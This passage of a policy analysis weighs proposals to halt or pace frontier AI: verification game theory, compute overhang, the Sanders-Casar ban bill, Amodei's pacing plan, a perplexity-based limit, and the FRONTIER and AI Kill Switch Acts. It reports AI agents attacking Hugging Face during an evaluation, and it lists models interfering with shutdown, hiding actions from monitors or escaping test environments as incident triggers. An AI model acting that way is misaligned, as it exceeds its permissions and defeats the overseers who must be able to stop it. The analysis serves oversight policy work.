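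"Pacing the Frontier", a statement whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, similarly says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the text in his newsletter.

Verification can change the result. Suppose inspectors have some chance of catching a cheat before it gains a lead. The honest developer then resumes work, and both get 20. With the lead worth 100, A's choice becomes:

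| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Value to A of cheating if B stops | Value to A of stopping if B cheats | A should stop if B's chance of stopping is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | Never |
| 25% | 80 | 5 | Never |
| 50% | 60 | 10 | 33% |
| 75% | 40 | 15 | 11% |
| 90% | 28 | 18 | 4% |

Inspections reduce both what each side gains by cheating and what it loses by being honest when the other side cheats. Even imperfect inspections can make an agreement possible, but false accusations could destroy it. If inspectors had a 3% chance each month of wrongly accusing an honest developer, there would be a 52% chance of at least one false accusation within two years.

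Verification works only if both developers want to avoid the race. If A valued both continuing at 90, more than the 80 from both stopping, it would continue even if inspectors were certain to catch it, unless they could also punish it. If A valued a race at −20, it would stop even if the other developer continued, because losing the race would be worth 0.

Barnett and Scher point out that inspectors can currently spot large AI projects relatively easily, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change. If a developer could train a dangerous model on a few hundred chips, inspectors would have far more sites to find, and their chance of catching a cheat in time could become too low for a halt to make sense.

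### Stored-up computing power

A halt to training would not necessarily stop factories from making chips. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year. After a two-year pause, the first new run could use 16 times as much computing power as the last run before the pause. If better methods had also cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, the new run would be equivalent to using 144 times as much computing power with the old methods. Developers would skip the models in between and miss any warning signs that might have appeared in them.

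This is a strong objection to a short pause that restricts only training. It is weaker if governments also limit new data centres, as proposed in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from March 2026. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train new models.

Governments could also require developers to resume in steps. If each training run could use at most twice as much computing power as the one before, developers would need four runs to reach 16 times the old level. With three months of testing between runs, this would take at least nine months. Improved methods are harder to control than computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares would also outlaw research into more efficient AI, but scientists can pursue an idea with very little equipment. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor people as well as chips.

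### The power to enforce, and the benefits forgone

Yudkowsky and Soares would ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. As a last resort, they would have governments destroy data centres run in breach of the rules. A body with this much authority could abuse it. If governments exempted their own military projects, the halt could also give a few states sole control of the most powerful AI.

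Barnett and Scher rate the danger of a lasting harmful regime as medium even under a successful halt. They respond that the alternatives also concentrate power, and they rate a US national project as worse in this respect. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't settle who would oversee the inspectors. An agreement would be much harder to abuse if it had no military exemption and used inspectors from several rival countries, but those terms would also make it much harder to negotiate.

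A halt would also delay or prevent the benefits of better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He wrote that his father had died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it.

About 62 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would prevent more deaths than it allowed only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of them, a 30-year halt would have to lower the risk by about 12 points.

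Existing models could still help doctors and scientists during a halt, which would reduce these losses. But Barnett and Scher think researchers might need decades before they could justify resuming development. Even if they agreed about the danger, some people could accept losing a year or two of new medicines much more readily than losing a lifetime of them.

### What the proposals would stop

Public proposals differ greatly in how much development they would stop, and for how long:

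| Proposal | What would trigger it | Scope | Duration | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Nothing further; it asked for an immediate pause | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Voluntary, with a government moratorium if companies refused |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nothing further; it asked for a prohibition | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | Left open |
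| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Passage of the law | Superintelligence, and other models above a computing threshold | Permanent for superintelligence; for the rest, until a new department is ready | Federal regulator, fines, bans and prison |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | A need for more time to deal with emerging risks | AI progress that outruns people's understanding or control | As long as needed to strengthen security and oversight | Coordination, since nobody wants to slow down alone |
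| Amodei's three steps, 2026 | The present speed of progress | Growth in frontier models' capabilities | Perhaps "an extra year or two" | Embedded evaluators, then agreements among companies and governments |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, organised the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. No leading developer paused in response to the letter. The 2025 statement avoided one of the letter's weaknesses by making the end of the ban depend on evidence instead of a date, but it did not specify how many scientists must agree or how governments should measure public support.

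The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further than bills that only require audits or create emergency powers. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House bill generally counts a system as advanced if its training used at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold each year.

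During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune advanced systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Read literally, the rule against modification could prevent a company from repairing a dangerous fault in a model that people already use. An exemption for safety repairs would solve this, but companies might then present ordinary improvements as repairs.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the bill would cover 2023 models of roughly that size. A computing threshold is easy to check but soon becomes outdated. If better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, a company could match today's 10^25 model after two years with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The department could keep up by adjusting the threshold each year, provided it knew about the better methods.

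Sanders and Casar have changed their definition of superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some existing models might already do. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead covers systems that exceed people in most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, a capability that a regulator could not safely test directly.

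In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar explains that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human input. Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could be imprisoned for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

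Sanders's Senate office presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own words. The office quotes earlier statements by Meta that it would "stop development", by OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and by Anthropic that it would pause scaling if its safeguards were inadequate. Unlike those promises, a law would still bind a company that later changed its policy.

Amodei wants companies to slow down without stopping. He first asks each frontier developer to give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, so they can check whether the developer follows its stated practices in training as well as in finished models. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination could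 be illegal without government support. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. Barnett and Scher think decades may be needed, and neither estimate has much evidence behind it. If Amodei is right, pacing might achieve most of what a halt would while sacrificing much less, but if safety research takes decades, pacing would only postpone the danger.

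Amodei also wants to keep China from overtaking the United States and its allies. He supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures to stop rivals from copying models by training on their answers. These policies would give American companies more room to slow down but make it harder to persuade China to cooperate.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to companies policing themselves, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic's offering document reinforces this concern. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the company tells investors there that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

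Mowshowitz also questions Amodei's strategy of encouraging competitors to copy Anthropic's safety practices. He argues that Anthropic encourages them to race towards superintelligence too. If even the best company's safeguards are inadequate, getting every company to adopt them is not enough.

### A limit based on perplexity

Pachocki proposed a more precise trigger on 22 November. Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass it until they met a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports his warning that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, faster than people improve monitoring and safety.

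To predict text, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N)/N,

and perplexity is e raised to that number. If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its log-perplexity would be about 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

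The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's results, which come from parts of its code that it kept out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the abilities that OpenAI associates with the earlier scores. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | OpenAI's account |
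|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| About 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further major abilities expected |

Unlike a computing threshold, a perplexity limit reflects better training methods as well as larger computers. But it misses improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from reasoning and later stages of training, which a perplexity limit would not have slowed. The other measurements in Pachocki's proposal would have to capture those improvements.

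Laboratories also divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same 400-byte passage with the same total loss of 80, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities will be 0.8 and 1.0. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested measuring the loss per byte, which would give both models the same score. Developers would also need a common set of test passages that none of them had used in training.

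Nobody can say in advance which abilities will appear at which perplexity score, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in response to OpenAI's graph. OpenAI's results show that perplexity fell as its models improved, but the fall may not have caused each new ability. Nor does anyone know the lowest possible score, a difficulty that Pachocki recognises, according to Mint. As models approach that minimum, small improvements in perplexity could bring much larger gains in ability.

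A model with lower perplexity can also be less accurate, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. For example, on ten questions with two possible answers each, one model might give the right answer a 60% probability every time. Its first choice is always right, and its log-perplexity is 0.51. Another might give the right answer 95% on nine questions and 20% on the tenth. It gets the tenth question wrong, but its log-perplexity is only 0.21.

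A developer could exploit this by making its model less confident in every prediction without changing its first choices. That could raise the measured perplexity enough for the model to appear to stay within the limit. Auditors would have to examine the model itself to detect the change, so access is again as important as the choice of measure.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and use for limits. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might come from the company's method of measurement. Microsoft, which has access to OpenAI's test data, published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft also uses OpenAI's tokens.

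Anthropic has not published comparable figures. Mowshowitz called on it to publish them, but noted that legal restrictions following its share sale might make this difficult before 14 December. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. Until developers agree on both, they can support the proposal without slowing down.

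### Those who reject a slowdown

President Trump has rejected a slowdown mainly on economic and competitive grounds. At the United Nations in September, he said he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and that "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero quotes him as responding to Amodei's plan with "whoever wins AI wins".

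Verification could change Trump's decision if he wants to continue AI development only because China might cheat, but not if he thinks it is better for both countries to continue than for both to stop. His remarks about growth suggest he would rather both continued, though politicians do not always reveal what they would accept in a negotiation.

Romero also reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and preserve American dominance. The objection has some basis, since Amodei calls for both global coordination and restrictions on China's access to chips. A joint limit that applied equally to both countries would be easier to defend in Beijing, but China would still have to allow some form of inspection.

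Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but doubted that companies would slow their research. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he suggested they could instead withhold new capabilities from public use. This would reduce misuse by customers but not the dangers of internal deployment.

Critics of the Sanders and Casar bill warn that it would weaken American competitiveness while China kept developing AI. Sanders answers that the two countries must negotiate, as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons. The bill would make an international ban the aim of American policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on China's agreement. In the press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, Sanders rejects pacing as too weak, comparing it to easing off the accelerator when a car heading for a cliff needs to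 brake.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who support the bill, one of whom thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. It also reports that the bill is unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to pass much milder rules.

In early November, the House bill was before the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate bill before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, wants Democrats to make a pause and a ban on superintelligence their first priority. If Congress does not pass the bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

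## Government capacity to act later

Lawmakers who reject a halt today may still want to be able to stop a dangerous model later. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why that is hard. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't know what harm it will do. Early in the twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people know the harm, so many depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

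In describing the evidence dilemma, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that a rule written too early may be wrong and hard to change. Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct. Xavier similarly advises public bodies to act on the best evidence available, be open about what is uncertain, and review the rules every three or six months. Stricter controls would start automatically when a stated warning sign appeared, but somebody has to notice the sign and have the legal authority to respond.

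### Preparing without deciding

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on becoming able to regulate well. Their essay makes four assumptions:

1. AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to gain its benefits and limit its risks.
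3. A technology with important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

A preview of the essay's website lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. The case for leaving development mostly unrestricted in the meantime depends on something like this assumption, but the case for building capacity doesn't, since skilled inspectors are as useful to pessimists as to optimists. In the essay, Winter and Bullock rely on a rough rule that new technologies have usually brought a net benefit in the long run, which is weak support when a failure might be irreversible.

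| Measure | What Winter and Bullock propose | The present gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers send sensitive safety information to a federal agency and publish the rest | The Trump administration abandoned a proposed federal reporting rule |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report serious dangers even if nobody has broken a law | California's SB 53 covers only staff who work on catastrophic risk |
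| Updatable definitions | An agency decides which models count as "frontier" and revises the definition | Legislatures take months or years to amend a statute |
| Testing | Congress gives the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, a legal basis and more money | Its British counterpart has about ten times the funding |
| Security of weights | The government writes detailed standards, voluntary except for companies that want federal contracts or grants | A government cannot hold back a model that a foreign state has stolen |

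They also want governments to hire more AI experts, including a reserve of specialists from companies who could help in an emergency.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows why definitions matter. It would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have updated the definition much faster than the legislature could.

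The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Regulators could raise that threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), but the summary mentions no power to lower it. A developer could therefore escape the law by using better methods to train an equally capable model with less computing than the threshold.

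### What preparation costs developers

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. This is plausible for reporting. They estimate that the abandoned federal rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. That estimate leaves out the work of running the tests, but leading developers already run them. Protecting whistleblowers costs companies little beyond an occasional unjustified lawsuit, and taxpayers would pay for government testers.

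The claim is weaker for audits, which Winter and Bullock admit are "not quite as light-touch". Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to their records, systems and staff. The organisation would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to say how it would correct any faults. If this work occupied 100 employees at $500,000 each, it would cost $50 million a year, or 1.5% of the annual spending of a company that only just met the bill's top threshold of $10 billion over three years. But if it also delayed a model worth $20 million a day by two weeks, that would cost another $280 million.

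Writing a voluntary security standard is cheap, but protecting model weights against a hostile state could cost much more, and Anthropic doubted that any company could do it alone. A company that needed federal contracts would have to pay for whatever the standard required.

Winter and Bullock are also too quick to conclude that almost any public spending is worthwhile. They argue that the stakes are so high that a measure with only a 5% chance of helping would repay its cost a thousand times over. But the return also depends on how much the measure would help. Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 5% chance of lowering the probability of a $100 trillion loss by a tenth of a percentage point. Its expected benefit is $5 billion, half its cost. If it could lower the probability by a full point, the expected benefit would be $50 billion. Skilled officials are also scarce, so a wasteful programme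 could take them away from a useful one.

### Repairing harm and withstanding it

Some harms may be easier to remedy than to predict. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that risk management cannot prevent unforeseeable harms, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns how to use AI. She recommends rules for particular uses rather than general rules, better ways to compensate victims, and insurance.

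Liability and insurance work well when harms are limited and fairly common. If an AI system recommends the wrong dose to a few hospital patients, courts can award compensation, and insurers can use records from many hospitals to set premiums. A hospital that checks the system's advice would pay less. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes a discussion draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make redress easier by letting victims sue a developer when its AI does something that would be unlawful for a person.

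Compensation works badly when the harm exceeds what the responsible company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most $1 billion because it can't pay more than it is worth. On average, it would save money by not buying a $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could cover such a loss.

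Mengesha argues for resilience, the ability to keep working during a failure and recover from it. If criminals attempt 1,000 serious attacks in a year and safeguards stop 99% of them, ten still succeed. Backup systems that halved the damage from each attack would reduce the total damage as much as safeguards that stopped 99.5% of attacks. They would also limit harm from stolen models and from models built by careless rivals.

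Developers have little reason to pay for this, because most of the benefit goes to others. In other fields, governments have therefore agreed on duties in advance. Under the International Health Regulations, for example, countries must report dangerous outbreaks within a fixed time. But Mengesha accepts that prevention is still the better investment for existential risk.

| Harm | Compensation afterwards | Resilience | Stopping the model |
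|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice, ordinary fraud | Works well if victims can trace the cause | Helps | Usually excessive |
| An attack on a power grid or payment system | Covers part of the loss | Backups can greatly reduce the damage | Helps if the developer still controls the model |
| Misuse of published or stolen weights | Little use if nobody can find the attacker | Often the main defence left | Too late for existing copies |
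| An engineered pandemic | Cannot restore lives | Early detection and vaccines help | Helps only before the attacker has what they need |
| Extinction or permanent loss of control | None | Little or none | Has to happen first |

### Powers to stop a model

The European Commission already has some power to remove a model from the market. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In the United States, the strongest proposals are the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced in the House with bipartisan support on 23 July 2026. State laws mainly require companies to disclose information.

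| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission considers it necessary to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | European Commission | No fixed deadline; it may hold talks with the developer first | EU courts; the measure normally stays in force meanwhile |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | Immediate; the first order lasts up to 45 days, later ones up to 90 | Expedited hearing, then federal courts in Washington |
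| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A serious incident has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | The developer acts as soon as practicable | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days; federal appeals court within 60 days |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A company breaks disclosure or reporting rules | State officials seek fines | Incident reports within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | State courts |

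In the EU, the Commission can already demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But withdrawing a model from Europe would not stop an American company from training it, using it internally or selling it elsewhere.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further by letting the Secretary suspend a model's development and internal use as well as its release. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, usually, later models trained substantially on its outputs. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, or $900 million over 90 days. That is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's market value, so the threat of criminal charges for wilful violations may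 matter more.

To keep a restriction in place beyond 45 days, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. If the developer had asked for a hearing, the Secretary would also have to decide the case before the 45 days ran out. Each renewal would need new findings based on current facts. These limits would make it harder for a government to punish a company it disliked, and also harder to keep a model off the market when officials suspected a danger but could not establish it.

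The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If officials treated a thousand attacks costing $5 million each as separate incidents, none would qualify, although the total damage would be $5 billion. Developers would have to report much smaller events. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post by a non-lawyer, reads the reporting rule as covering any model that escapes its test environment, even if it does no harm. Officials could therefore know about a worrying pattern without being able to act on it.

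The bill also leaves the hardest question to outside assessors, who would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessors who disagree about the probability of disaster, or about whose interests count, would reach different answers. The summary gives no minimum probability for an emergency order either.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is triggered by events, so applying it doesn't require settling most arguments about probability. Qualifying incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Companies would also have to maintain the technical means to shut a model down, so they could act without waiting for an order. The fine for ignoring an order would be up to $20 million a day.

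However, the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face, so the company could argue that the exclusion applies. Officials could reply that breaking into another company's computers is not testing in a controlled environment. The bill also covers only companies that sell access to the technology, so it may not apply to a model that a developer uses only internally.

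The board in the opening case might face no order under either American bill, even though its model failed four tests. The Kill Switch Act would not apply because the failures happened during testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to choose between the two teams' estimates and defend that choice at a hearing.

### Voluntary oversight and the new Congress

President Trump has preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026, Mollenkamp reported in CQ-Roll Call that Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Developers therefore do not need a licence or the government's approval to release a model.

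In September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reports that the accord leaves room for later regulation. It may spread good habits quickly, since companies did not have to wait for Congress. But it offers little protection if a company finds a safeguard too expensive, and it gives officials no power to stop a model.

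Congress had done little by the midterm elections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. House Speaker Mike Johnson said lawmakers could not rush AI legislation, and Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

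The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If Democrats vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

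The FRONTIER Act has 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But a dispute over state laws may end that support. The original bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk, including parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two main authors, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes and that she may proceed without him.

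Winter and Bullock's argument favours Trahan's version. They warn against removing state laws before a federal replacement exists, because Congress passes so few laws that it might never pass one. A single national standard would still be easier for companies to follow, and the federal government can employ specialists that most states cannot.

### Could officials act in time?

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the FRONTIER Act had been law, OpenAI would have had to report the incident by 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. The Kill Switch Act would have given it until 4 August. Only OpenAI's own monitoring could have stopped this attack, though reports on that schedule could help officials prevent another.

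An outside assessor might give an earlier warning. The FRONTIER Act would require an assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But if the bill became law on 1 March 2027, regulators would have until late August to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the first licence. If regulators met their deadline and issued a licence immediately, this requirement would take effect in late August 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human researchers during 2027 unless developers slow down. If they are right, the most important models could exist before anyone had to assess them.

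A warning is useful only if the official who receives it is able and willing to act. Suppose there is a 60% chance that officials learn of a danger early enough, a 50% chance that they can gather enough evidence for an order, and a 50% chance that the Secretary is willing to sign it. If these are independent, the chance of a timely order is 15%. If the Secretary were certain to sign, it would be 30%.

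Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would be the only federal official able to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so much would depend on the Secretary's judgement. A Secretary who agreed with Trump about AI might never use the power, while another might abuse it. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals for fear of abuse. They cite the Department of War, which they argue used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Congress could reduce the risks of inaction and abuse by letting an independent body start the process and requiring quick court review, though each extra step would take time.

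Government powers to act later are most likely to work against a danger that builds over weeks, or one that testers find before release. For an attack that takes hours, a developer needs monitors that can shut the model down without waiting for an official.

Some preparation doesn't depend on Trump accepting new regulation. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, and from January they will have the power to demand documents and testimony. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety plans to help Congress respond to incidents. National Law Review notes that AI measures could also pass as part of spending or defence bills, which are harder for a president to veto. Such a bill could easily include more money for government testers. Testers cannot stop a model, but without them a Secretary would have to rely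 largely on the developer's own account of the danger.
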